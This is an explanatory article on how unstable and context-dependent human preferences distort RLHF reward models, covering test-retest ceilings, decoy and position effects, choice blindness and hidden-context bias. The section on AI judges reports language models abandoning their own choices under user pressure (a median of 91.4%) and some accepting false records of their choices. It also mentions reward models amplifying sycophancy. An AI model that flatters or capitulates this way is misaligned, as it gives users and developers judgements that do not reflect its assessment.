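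Ten of the participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 51 cases, a test–retest agreement of 68.0%. Agreement was 73.9% when the person had first called a response much better (34 of 46) and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better (17 of 29).

Reversals were more common when the options were close, as a random-utility model predicts, but the sample is too small to be sure of this pattern. The gap in reversal rates between slight and strong preferences was 15 points, with a 95% range of about −7 to 37 points. That range treats all 75 comparisons as independent, although they come from ten people.

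### The limit on prediction

Inconsistency puts a ceiling on how well any model can predict a person's choices. Suppose that someone gives their usual answer to a pair with probability p, which is at least one half, and that their answers in two sessions are independent. They agree with themselves if they give the usual answer twice or the unusual one twice, so the agreement rate is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

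Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

With 68% agreement, 2a − 1 is 0.36 and its square root is 0.6, so p is 0.8. A model does best by always predicting the person's usual answer, which is right 80% of the time.

This assumes that p is the same for every pair. Suppose instead that people always give the same answer on 36% of pairs and toss a coin on the other 64%. Agreement is still 68%, since two tosses match half the time. But the best model now predicts only 68% of choices correctly, because it can do no better than chance on the coin tosses.

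The limit on accuracy always lies between these two cases. If d = 2p − 1, the agreement rate on a pair is (1 + d²)/2 and the best possible accuracy is (1 + d)/2. Since d is between 0 and 1, its average across pairs is at least the average of d² and at most the square root of that average.

| Comparisons | Agreement | Limit if p is the same for every pair | Limit if every pair is either fixed or a coin toss |
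|---|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 68.0% | 80% | 68% |
| First called much better | 73.9% | 85% | 74% |
| First called slightly better | 58.6% | 71% | 59% |

So if the true agreement rate is 68%, a model's maximum accuracy on such pairs is 80%. With 75 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from 57% to 79%, which would put the maximum accuracy between 69% and 88%. Clustering among the ten participants widens the range.

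Ties could change the estimate just as much. All 75 comparisons began with a preference for one response, and a later answer of "about the same" counted as disagreement. In the main study, 18% of judgements were ties. If that share held in the second session, about 14 of the 24 disagreements would be ties and ten would be reversals. Without the ties, agreement would be 84% and the upper limit 91%.

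When the independence assumption fails, the formula can overestimate or underestimate how predictable a person is. People who remember their first answer and repeat it will look more consistent than they are. The formula underestimates predictability when preferences change between sessions, because a model with recent data could follow the change. A model can also exceed the limit if its inputs include something that sways the answer, such as which response came first.

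Researchers often treat the agreement rate itself as the limit on a model's accuracy. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compares its model's 72.8% accuracy on strong preferences with the 73.9% agreement rate and describes the model as approaching human consistency. The agreement rate alone can't show whether the model has little room left to improve or is 12 points short of the limit.

The same confusion affects scores that divide a model's accuracy by human agreement. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) repeated 17 survey tasks with over 2,000 people and found an average test–retest accuracy of 81.7%, with partial credit for numerical answers that were close. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), language models imitating these people reached 71.7%, or about 87.7% of the human figure. A perfect model would score 118% on this scale for someone who gives their usual answer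 80% of the time, so a score of 87.7% doesn't mean the models were 87.7% of the way to perfection.

Agreement between different people is an even poorer guide to how accurate a personalised model can be. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) takes the 71.4% agreement between its expert annotators as a practical upper bound for models trained on their labels. But if one expert always prefers the shorter of two reports and another always prefers the longer, they will never agree, yet a model that knows who is answering could predict both perfectly.

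When a model exceeds an estimated ceiling, the estimate is the first thing to check. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which deals with emotion labels, treats such a result as a warning that the ceiling may be too low, that test labels may have leaked into training, or that the ceiling and the model's score may have been calculated differently. It also estimates the ceiling from half of the annotators and tests models on the other half, so that the ceiling and the score don't depend on the same chance errors.

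The limit applies to a person's recorded answers, which may differ from their preferences. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that an annotator either considers a pair carefully or labels it at random. Suppose Ana firmly prefers A but pays attention only 60% of the time. She picks A whenever she pays attention and half the time when she doesn't, which comes to 80% overall, so her agreement rate is also 68%. A model that always predicted A would match only 80% of her labels, even though it would be right about her preference every time. Ghafouri and colleagues say that inattention can't fully explain inconsistencies, because they persist among annotators who pass attention checks.

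### Repeated choices between patients

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study with repeated comparisons. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They saw eight features of each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past drinking. There were five sessions of 60 comparisons each, about two days apart, and 404 people completed at least three sessions with valid answers.

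Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and which side each patient appeared on, partly to stop people recognising a repeat. People departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison.

These figures correspond to 1 − p in the formula above, so the gap between them and the memory study's disagreement rate is smaller than it looks. A departure rate of 6% gives 89% agreement between two answers, and a rate of 20% gives 68%, the same as in the memory study. The departure rates also slightly understate inconsistency, because the researchers identified each person's usual answer from the same few responses that they then scored. Even someone who answers six times by tossing a coin will match their own more common answer 66% of the time on average.

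People changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that the two patients were nearly equal in priority, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. People who relied on more features also changed their answers more often, and those who took longer to answer did so slightly more often. The result for slower people is evidence against careless clicking as the main cause, since careless people tend to answer quickly.

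Keswani and colleagues also tested whether people's reasons were shifting, by fitting a separate model to each person's choices in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation was weak (−0.12) and a model fitted to 60 choices has sizeable errors. The 153 people who were less stable than the median in both their answers and their fitted models were harder to predict. A Bradley–Terry neural network trained separately on each person had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for them than for the 147 people who were stable on both measures.

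Some of that gap is unavoidable, because unstable answers lower the limit. But in three of four tests, the unstable group's errors also increased with the number of questions since training. Noise of constant strength would make the error rate higher, but wouldn't make it keep rising over successive questions, so at least some of these people were probably changing how they decided.

It is harder to say whether a model should follow the change. People in the more stable groups came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later choices better to learn from, or they may have been tired and taken a shortcut, which would make the earlier ones better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't distinguish these explanations from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. Their participants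 were also members of the public making hypothetical decisions, and doctors might be more consistent.

### Judgements revised after use

People may change their assessment of a particular response while their general preferences stay the same, since they may notice the response's faults only when they rely on it. Their general preferences can be more stable. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 92% of returning participants said that a description of ideal AI behaviour they had written roughly 22 months earlier still represented their preferences.

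Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, looked for such revisions in everyday use. For two weeks, eight people used a browser extension that asked them to rate their chatbot conversations soon afterwards. The extension asked for a second rating when an email arrived that seemed related to an earlier conversation. The study captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them again after an average of 44 hours.

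Trust changed in 40 of the 71 cases, falling in 32 and rising in eight. The average change in trust across all cases was −0.38 on a five-point scale (p = 0.045). Relevance changed in 54 cases, falling in 36 and rising in 18. The evidence for a real drop in trust is weak because it comes from eight people and trust was only one of five qualities tested. Homework made up 69% of the captured conversations, so the result may not apply to other uses.

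The reasons people gave are more persuasive than the statistics. One participant had confidently repeated ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy to colleagues, until one of them explained that the policy had been repealed. Others ran code that a model had written or compared its travel suggestions with other sources.

A test–retest score would count this participant's revised rating as inconsistency, just like the scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a greeting, even though the participant had good reason to change their mind. Averaging the two ratings to remove noise would keep half the error in the immediate rating. A reward model trained only on immediate ratings would learn to give a high score to an answer that sounded reliable but was wrong.

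## How the way of asking changes a choice

Repeating a question shows how often someone's answer changes. More often, decision researchers add an option, reword the question, reverse the order or ask for a rating instead of a choice, then check whether the answers move in a predictable direction. Most of this research used gambles and consumer products, and only some of the effects have since been found in people's judgements of AI responses.

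### Adding a third option

Suppose Ana asks a chatbot for help choosing a laptop. Response A compares eight laptops and takes four minutes to read. Response B compares four and takes two. If she prefers A to B, she should still prefer A to B when a third response appears beside them. Choice theorists call this principle independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). A stricter version requires the ratio between the chances of choosing A and B to stay the same whatever else is on offer. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) applies this version to reward models.

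The Bradley–Terry model has the strict version built in when developers extend it to more than two responses. The probability of choosing A from a set becomes

exp(r(A)) / (sum of exp(r) over every response in the set)

Dividing this by the same expression for B leaves exp(r(A) − r(B)), and the other responses drop out.

People depart from IIA in at least three ways. The table illustrates them with invented choice shares, starting from an even split between A and B. Under IIA, the ratio in the last column would always be 1.

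| Third response | Effect | Shares after adding it | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven laptops, five minutes: worse than A in both respects, but more thorough than B | Attraction: A gains from the comparison | A 60%, B 38%, third 2% | 1.6 |
| Twelve laptops, six minutes: A is now in the middle | Compromise: A gains as the moderate option | A 45%, B 30%, third 25% | 1.5 |
| Eight laptops, four minutes: A in different words | Similarity: the near-copy takes choices from A | A 25%, B 50%, third 25% | 0.5 |

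Trueblood et al. (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, trace the attraction effect to Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), the similarity effect to Tversky (1972) and the compromise effect to Simonson (1989).

A's own share rises only in the attraction row. That breaks a weaker principle called regularity, which says that adding an option can't make any of the original ones more popular. If Ana wants a thorough answer on half her days and a quick one on the other half, adding a near-copy of A will split her thorough days between A and the copy. This produces the similarity row exactly, without changing what she wants on any day. No mixture of daily preferences like this can produce the attraction row, because on any given day a new option can only take the choice away from A, so the inferior response must have changed how she sees A or B.

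### How dependable the attraction effect is

The attraction effect became one of the best-known findings in consumer research, but Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, did not find it in any of 19 studies with fairly realistic options, such as drinks that people could taste. In one study, adding a diluted grape drink lowered the share choosing normal grape from 53% to 39%, whereas the attraction effect would have raised it.

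They then kept the options the same and varied only how people saw one attribute. The table gives the share of people who chose the option that the decoy, an inferior option, was meant to make more attractive.

| Options | Attribute shown as a number | Attribute shown as a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles, first study | 14% without the decoy, 28% with it | 24% without, 26% with |
| Gambles, second study | 21% without, 37% with | 34% without, 35% with |
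| Televisions | 33% without, 57% with | 53% without, 35% with |

One replication by Frederick and colleagues is closer to judging text. Using the same materials, they reproduced the attraction effect from an earlier experiment that had described quality with both a number and a few words. When they removed the numbers and left the words, the effect disappeared.

Simonson replied in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications* that the effect naturally disappears when other considerations matter more or people are unlikely to notice that one option is inferior, but often appears when price is one of the attributes. In *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers and 29,538 observations, Cai and Pleskac found that all three effects reliably changed the ratio between the original options, but attraction and compromise had only a weak effect on an option's own share. The evidence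 against IIA is therefore stronger than the evidence against regularity. *Attribute commensurability and context effects in preferential choice* (Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood, 2024) reports two experiments with 954 adults. Attraction and compromise effects were robust when people couldn't directly compare the attributes' scales, and the patterns were different when they could.

We can only infer from this research that attraction and compromise effects occur when people judge AI responses. Two pages of prose seldom differ on a couple of visible numbers, which is a reason to expect weak effects. But a developer who samples several responses from one model may well get two that are nearly identical except for an obvious mistake in one, making it easy to see which is worse.

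AI systems that make choices can break IIA too. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports a preregistered test of a commercial model that picks from a list. Every added option changed the odds between the original two, in the direction of the similarity effect. Adding an option that resembled the wrong answer raised the log-odds of the right one by 0.099, which turns an even chance into 52.5%. Such shifts matter when developers use AI models to supply missing preference labels.

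### Pairs taken from a larger set

An attraction effect requires a third response, so it can't occur when a person compares only two. But some preference pairs come from ratings of more than two responses. In PRISM, people rated up to four responses to their opening prompt, all on the same screen. Four ratings give up to six pairs, and the other two responses may have influenced the preference in each pair.

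Suppose Ana would rate A at 64 and B at 66 if she saw only those two. When the screen also shows a decoy, a visibly worse version of A, she rates A at 70 and B at 62. The dataset then contains a pair labelled A over B, and a developer who keeps only that pair can't see the decoy that probably caused the label. Nobody has established that PRISM contains such cases, and a decoy may affect ratings differently from choices.

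The similarity effect can do more damage, depending on how developers build the pairs. Xu and colleagues consider a prompt with one short response from GPT-3.5 and three more informative ones from GPT-4. Suppose Ana wants an informative answer on 70% of occasions and has no preference among those three. She picks each of them about 23% of the time and the short response 30% of the time. The fitted rewards then satisfy

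exp(r(short) − r(informative)) = 0.30 / (0.70 / 3) = 1.29

The short response gets a reward 0.25 higher, although she usually wants an informative one. The ranking stays wrong until she wants an informative answer more than 75% of the time. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this reversal with simulated choices. They say the problem isn't pronounced in the usual method, which fits a reward model to comparisons of two responses.

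Splitting the four-way choice into pairs afterwards doesn't help if the developer only pairs the winner with each loser. When Ana picks the short response, it beats three informative ones, but when she picks an informative response, the short one loses only once. Over 100 occasions, the short response wins 90 of these pairs and loses 70, which gives the same ratio of 1.29. Having Ana rate all four responses avoids this, because whenever she prefers an informative response, all three informative responses outscore the short one.

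A model can also drop IIA. *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2018) describes models in which an item's score depends on the other items in the set. In its worked example, *a* ranks above *b* when the third item is *c*, and below *b* when it is *d*. Fitting such a model requires a record of the whole set, which has usually been discarded when a dataset contains only pairs.

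### Wording and position

In a framing effect, people choose differently when the same facts appear in different words. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% chose the programme that would save 200 people for certain. When they were described as deaths, only 22% chose the same programme, now worded as one in which 400 people would die.

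Evidence of framing effects in AI feedback is less clear-cut. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites research in which small changes to wording or display shifted the preferences people gave for RLHF. The reactor prompts in *PluriHarms* also suggest a framing effect, but they did not restate the same facts as closely as the two disease problems did.

Position effects are easier to test because researchers can shuffle the options. Wu describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason.

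With AI responses, the average effect is much smaller. In *PRISM-X*, people ranked four models after talking to all of them side by side. They ranked the model in the last position best in 28.6% of trials, against an expected 25%, and the models in the other three positions best in close to 24% each. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of ratings and choices, people preferred the second response more often by 5.1 percentage points, equivalent to a Bradley–Terry margin of about 0.1, but stronger models may have supplied more of the second responses, which would explain the gap without any bias. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports no overall human bias. With the order randomised, people chose the second response almost exactly half the time.

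A published average that shows an even split between the first and second response doesn't rule out position bias in individual raters. If half the raters choose the first of two equally good responses 60% of the time, and the other half choose the second 60% of the time, the pooled share is 50%, but each rater has a position effect equivalent to a margin of 0.41.

AI stand-ins for people are far more sensitive than people to the order of the options. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o played each participant, and when it held the conversations itself, it ranked the first model best in 44.9% of trials and the last model best in 7.2%. In *Automated Concept Discovery*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response more than 60% of the time. Developers who use such judgements to fill gaps in a person's record may add a bias that the person doesn't have.

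### Choosing and rating

People can also reverse a preference when they move from choosing to scoring. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. The usual explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing gives more weight to the chance of winning. Because most reversals went the same way, random error alone can't explain them. Slovic (1995) used such findings to argue that people often construct their preferences as they answer.

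*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared choices between two AI responses with separate ratings of each on a scale from 1 to 7. It reports that the two formats disagree about 60% of the time, but most disagreements in its 500 human comparisons involved a tie. One format produced a tie and the other a winner in 45.0% of these comparisons, while the formats favoured opposite responses in 14.2%.

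A tie in only one format is weak evidence of inconsistency. Someone who gives two responses a 6 may still like one slightly better, and a seven-point scale is too coarse to record the difference. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs whose responses had the same helpfulness score. The reversals are stronger evidence, since they make up about a third of the cases where both formats produced a winner. But the annotators who compared a pair may not have been the ones who rated it, so some of these reversals may be disagreements between people.

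Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, removed that complication by giving the same people both tasks. They recruited 33 graduate students in computer science and used 720 prompts, each with two responses. Each student rated 80 responses individually from 1 to 5. The students also compared the same responses in 40 pairs, at a different time and in a different order, and could answer "no preference".

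Students' choices matched their own ratings 60% of the time. In 28% of cases only one format produced a preference, and in 12% the two formats favoured opposite responses. Agreement was about as low between two different students who chose between the same responses (59%), but they favoured opposite responses more often (19%).

We can't attribute the whole 40% to format, because the students never repeated a task in the same format and we don't know how often they would have changed their answers anyway. The only close comparison is the 68.0% test–retest agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, but that figure comes from different people, leaves out initial ties and has a margin of error that easily includes 60%.

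*PRISM-X* comes closer to isolating the effect of format, because people rated and ranked the same four conversations in one sitting. They ranked their highest-rated model first 68.8% of the time. A change of mind over several days can't explain the mismatches in the other cases, but careless answers and tied ratings might.

These studies establish that ratings and choices of AI responses often differ, but not that there is a reversal in a consistent direction, like the one with bets. Bansal and colleagues suggest in their abstract that people reward dense responses when rating and accurate ones when choosing, but in one of their examples the dense response was chosen and lost marks in the ratings.

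Whether people rate responses or choose between them can affect which system looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by choosing, the choice-trained model raised the win rate against a reference system by 11.2 points and the ratings-trained model by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 points for the choice-trained model and 5 for the ratings-trained model. An evaluation in only one format would not have shown that the choice-trained model's large lead depended on how people judged.

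### Defending a choice one didn't make

Wu's main experiment instead tests whether people notice when someone else changes their answer after they have given it. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a change "choice blindness". In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces and detected only 13% of the secret swaps at the time.

Wu recruited 50 people online and showed each of them 20 pairs of AI responses. After some of the choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four trials per person, the page showed the response they had rejected. The response was not labeled A or B, and the other response was no longer visible.

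Participants objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9%). In 39 of the 50 cases, the participant objected to none of the four swaps. One participant had chosen a response that explained how the planet Venus, the "morning star", came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then displayed a response that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

This was not typical. Wu sorted the reasons by which response they fitted.

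| What people wrote | Swapped trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they chose | 18 | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the response they had actually chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the substituted response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Gave reasons too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% |

People clearly defended the wrong response in about a fifth of the trials. In a third of trials, their reasons still followed the original choice, which suggests they remembered something of it or hadn't read the new page closely. Some may have noticed the swap and said nothing. Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, and nine described it afterwards although they had never objected during the task. Language models did the initial sorting. A complaint about a response's quality counted as detection only if the person also said it was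 the wrong response.

Each person in this experiment chose before the swap, so an ordinary labelling system would have stored the correct label in all 200 trials. The 91% therefore measures how poorly people monitor their choices and reasons under these conditions. It doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong, although Wu argues that silent participants produce a corrupted training signal. Wu also trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels, but those experiments test how much harm such errors would do if they occurred.

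The finding suggests that asking users to confirm or explain their recorded choices may be an unreliable way to catch mistakes. If a software fault reversed a label, many users would probably approve it, at least on a page that showed only one response. Wu notes that professional labelling tools often keep both responses visible, which could make swaps much easier to spot. A written reason is also weak evidence that a label reflects a settled value, since people can give reasons for choosing a response they rejected a moment earlier. Wu cites earlier experiments with faces in which a false record of someone's choice influenced what they chose next, but didn't test this with AI responses.

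### The same test on AI judges

Wu ran a parallel test on fifteen language models, all dating from 2025 or earlier, from eight providers. Each model compared two responses and explained its choice. The experimenter then calmly thanked the model for preferring the response it had rejected and asked it to elaborate.

Nine of the models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. These rates are far below the human rate, but the models had an easier task because their original answers and explanations were still in their context. When Wu had the models give only a label at first, acceptance rose significantly for four of the fifteen. For DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still almost never accepted the false statement, perhaps because they referred back to the two responses or the recorded label.

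Open pressure changed the models' choices much more often than a false record did. In another condition, the experimenter correctly stated the model's choice, said that the other response was much better and suggested that the model reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91.4% across the thirteen models with valid results. Wu didn't put people under the same pressure, so the experiment can't show whether they would give in less often. Developers who use AI judges to stand in for a user should keep any hint of the expected answer out of the prompt.

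## How a context effect is learned as a personal value

The position of a response, the wording of a question and the user's mood can change a choice. A reward model's training data rarely includes these factors, so the model can fit the labels only by using features of the responses.

Context effects can arguably turn into apparent values. Choices depend partly on context that the training data omits. In a small sample, that context will often coincide with some feature of the responses, such as length, and the fitted weight on that feature then absorbs the context's effect. Each step of this argument is open to a reasonable objection, but some of the objections are much stronger for a large pool of labellers than for one person.

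### From the left side of the screen to conciseness

Suppose Carla doesn't care how long a response is but favours whichever one is on the left, with log-odds of 1. She therefore picks the left-hand response 73.1% of the time. Each pair contains one concise and one long response, and the concise one happened to be on the left in 80% of the pairs. Her chance of choosing it is

0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.269 = 0.639

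A reward model whose only input is conciseness will fit this with a weight of ln(0.639 / 0.361) = 0.57. If developers then train a language model on that reward with β = 0.25, the odds of a concise response rise almost tenfold, even though the user has no preference about length.

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) gives the standard formula for linear regression, in which the bias is the effect of the missing variable multiplied by how closely it tracks the variable in the model. The bias is zero only if one of these is zero. In Carla's case, the missing variable's effect is 1, and the concise response was on the left 60 percentage points more often than on the right, so the formula gives 0.6. The logistic curve reduces this to 0.57.

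Position effects are probably too small to matter for most people. With a side preference of 0.1, about the size of the average gap in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the same imbalance would produce a weight of only 0.06. But some people may have stronger side preferences than the average, and there is little evidence on how large the effects of mood or setting are.

### Recording the context

The obvious remedy is to add position to the model, so that the margin depends on both conciseness and side. With enough labels, Carla's weight on conciseness then goes to 0 and her weight on the left side goes to 1. Developers can easily record position, device and time of day, but they can record a mood or a belief only by asking about it.

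*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Its examples include the labeller's identity, the day of the week and momentary errors of judgement.

Recording the context is not always enough to predict a person's choices. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives conditions under which preference data can predict how someone would choose between responses they haven't seen. One is that nothing unrecorded influences both which pairs a person judges and how they judge them. This condition easily fails when people write their own prompts. For example, medical experts ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and may also like jargon more than other users. Another condition, called overlap, is that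 every kind of pair has some chance of appearing in every context.

If Carla judged 15 pairs, the concise response was on the right in only three of them, and separating the effect of length from the effect of side depends heavily on those three. With 15 pairs, the standard error of her weight on conciseness is about 0.73. If the concise response had always been on the left, no number of labels could separate the two effects.

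Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with a dataset in which some labels reflect helpfulness and others harmlessness. They gave the reward models each labeller's aim as an input. When labellers with one aim had judged only one type of prompt, all three models they tried were just under 55% accurate on the other type. Accuracy improved when the training data mixed aims and prompts, and it improved more for the models designed to separate aims from prompts.

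Developers can also ask people for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) splits the reward for a robot's behaviour into a part related to the stated reason, such as avoiding collisions, and a remainder. It then trains the related part to explain the choice. This should help when people know why they chose. But Carla might well say that she liked the shorter answer, since people seldom cite position as a reason. In Wu's experiment, some people defended a response they had rejected.

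### Randomising the order

If developers shuffle the two responses, conciseness and the left side are uncorrelated on average, but any one sample of n pairs has a chance correlation, typically of size 1/√n. The table applies Carla's side preference of 1 to a large pool and to one person.

| | Pool of 22,500 pairs | One person's 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical chance correlation between conciseness and the left side | 0.007 | 0.26 |
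| Typical false weight on conciseness from that correlation | 0.006 | 0.24 |
| Standard error of the weight from all sources | 0.013 | 0.52 |

So randomising almost eliminates the problem in the pool, but leaves one person with a typical false weight of 0.24.

This is less damaging than it looks, because the 0.52 already includes the 0.24. When someone is indifferent to length and the developers shuffle every pair independently, each label is equally likely to favour the concise or the long option, even if the person tends to pick one side. Randomising turns the bias into chance error, which a method will allow for if it tracks its uncertainty, but not if it treats the fitted weight as exact.

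Coincidences are also more likely in a model with many features. Over 15 pairs, a particular feature has a 3.5% chance of falling on the same side at least 12 times. With 32 unrelated features, the chance that at least one does so is about two in three.

Randomising sides also makes the fitted weight slightly too low for people who have both a real preference and a side preference. If Ana's weight on conciseness is 1.39 and she shares Carla's side preference, she chooses the concise response 92% of the time when it is on the left and 60% when it is on the right. The average is 76%, which gives a fitted weight of 1.13.

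### Moods and shared biases

Shuffling the responses corrects for Carla's preference for one side of the screen, but not for the effect of being in a hurry, which favours the concise response on either side.

Suppose that Carla's mood adds a random amount to her weight on conciseness for a whole session, with a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the fitted weight is then roughly

1 / (number of sessions) + 4 / (number of labels)

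With 15 labels from one evening, the typical error is 1.13. Collecting 150 labels that evening reduces it only to 1.01, because the person gives them all in the same mood. Fifteen labels from 15 different evenings reduce it to 0.58. If 1,500 people give 15 labels each, their separate moods contribute only about 0.03 to the error in the pooled weight.

Pooling people's choices doesn't remove a bias they all share. If all 1,500 people lean towards long answers by 0.5 because length looks like effort, the pooled weight on length will be about 0.5 too high, however many people there are. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence of such shared biases, including that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets and that annotators reward sycophancy. Reward models can exaggerate these patterns. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that the responses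 people preferred in a sample of 2,500 training examples skewed towards biased features, and reports that the trained models often relied on such features more than people did.

More labels help only if they break the correlation between position and conciseness. If an app tends to show its more concise model on the left, then even with a million labels, the estimate of Carla's weight on conciseness will be very precise but still wrong, at 0.57.

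*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar failure in simulated robots, using preferences generated from a known reward. With 52,326 preference pairs, the reward model for an arm-reaching task predicted 96.6% of test preferences correctly. However, a robot trained on the learned reward spun its arm and reached the target 10% of the time, compared with 83% for one trained on the true reward. In the training data, fast movement was weakly correlated with success.

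In a feeding task, they also removed information about the food from the reward model's inputs, although the preferences still depended on it. Success fell from 97% to 4%. The reward model put too much weight on the remaining inputs, such as the distance from spoon to mouth, and the robot brought the spoon close but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information, so removing it impaired reward learning rather than the robot's ability to do the task.

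An ordinary accuracy test may miss the error, because the test pairs usually contain the same coincidence as the training pairs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on pairs in which truthfulness and instruction-following were correlated to different degrees. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on similar pairs fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%.

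Shrinkage reduces the false weight, but it would reduce a real one by the same amount. With 15 labels, a λ of 2 and a shared weight of zero, it lowers Carla's weight from 0.57 to 0.36. The reduction gets smaller as labels accumulate. With 150 labels in the same proportions, shrinkage lowers her weight only to 0.54.

*Personalize at Test Time* (2026), which deals with image generation, shrinks each user's weights towards a part shared by all users. But if most users favour the response on the left and the app usually puts concise responses there, the shared part will also include a mistaken preference for concision, and shrinkage will pull new users' weights towards it.

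### One person in two moods

So far the hidden context has distorted a single weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that when the context is hidden, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs that are all equally likely to appear, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

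Suppose Ana compares a short answer, a full answer and a padded version of the full one. On the 60% of evenings when she is hurried, she ranks them, from best to worst, short, full, padded. On the other 40% she is curious and ranks them full, padded, short. The reward model's training data includes her choices but not whether she was hurried or curious.

| | Share of wins against short | Against full | Against padded | Average |
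|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Full | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Padded | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The full answer has the highest average, so it gets the highest reward. Solving the Bradley–Terry equations puts its reward 0.31 above the short answer's, which implies that Ana chooses the full answer over the short one 58% of the time, but she does so 40% of the time. Without the padded answer in the data, the short answer would come first by 0.41.

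The right ranking depends on how much value Ana loses when she gets the wrong answer in each mood. If she loses 5 units by getting the full answer when she is hurried, and 1 unit by getting the short one when she is curious, the short answer is better by 2.6 on average. If the losses are 1 and 5 instead, the full answer is better by 1.4. Her choices are identical in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, no method can recover the average value of each response from comparisons alone when the context is hidden, even with unlimited data.

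Some kinds of hidden context don't distort the ranking. If the fluctuations in each response's value are independent and follow the same distribution, the Bradley–Terry fit still orders responses by their average value, under mild conditions. Momentary errors of judgement may behave roughly this way. Ana's moods don't, because they move the values of the full and padded answers up and down together.

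The theorem is more often discussed in relation to many people than to one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooled comparisons don't yield a neutral "human preference", since the scores also depend on how developers sampled the pairs and fitted the model. One person's choices are also pooled if they were made in different moods, and personalising the model by user doesn't separate those moods.

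Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores, which should be wide where hidden context matters. They tested it on the dataset with separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels. In one version, the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness labels and 77% when it was trained on the harmlessness labels, but 53% when it was trained on both with nothing to distinguish them. A low percentage is a useful sign that something is missing, but it doesn't identify what.

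### Other responses in the data

Ana's padded answer changed the order of the other two. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is supposed to rule this out. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies IIA, but the ranking it produces from a mixture of moods depends on which responses are in the dataset. Adding three near-copies of the padded answer would raise the full answer's average to 88% and leave the short one at 60%.

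Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that near-duplicate responses can shift the rewards that the standard method learns from pairs. Their remedy gives a response less weight the more it resembles others in the data. The shift comes from combining duplicates with hidden context. Duplicates don't cause it when one person's choices all follow a single Bradley–Terry model, because the fit then converges to that person's true rewards.

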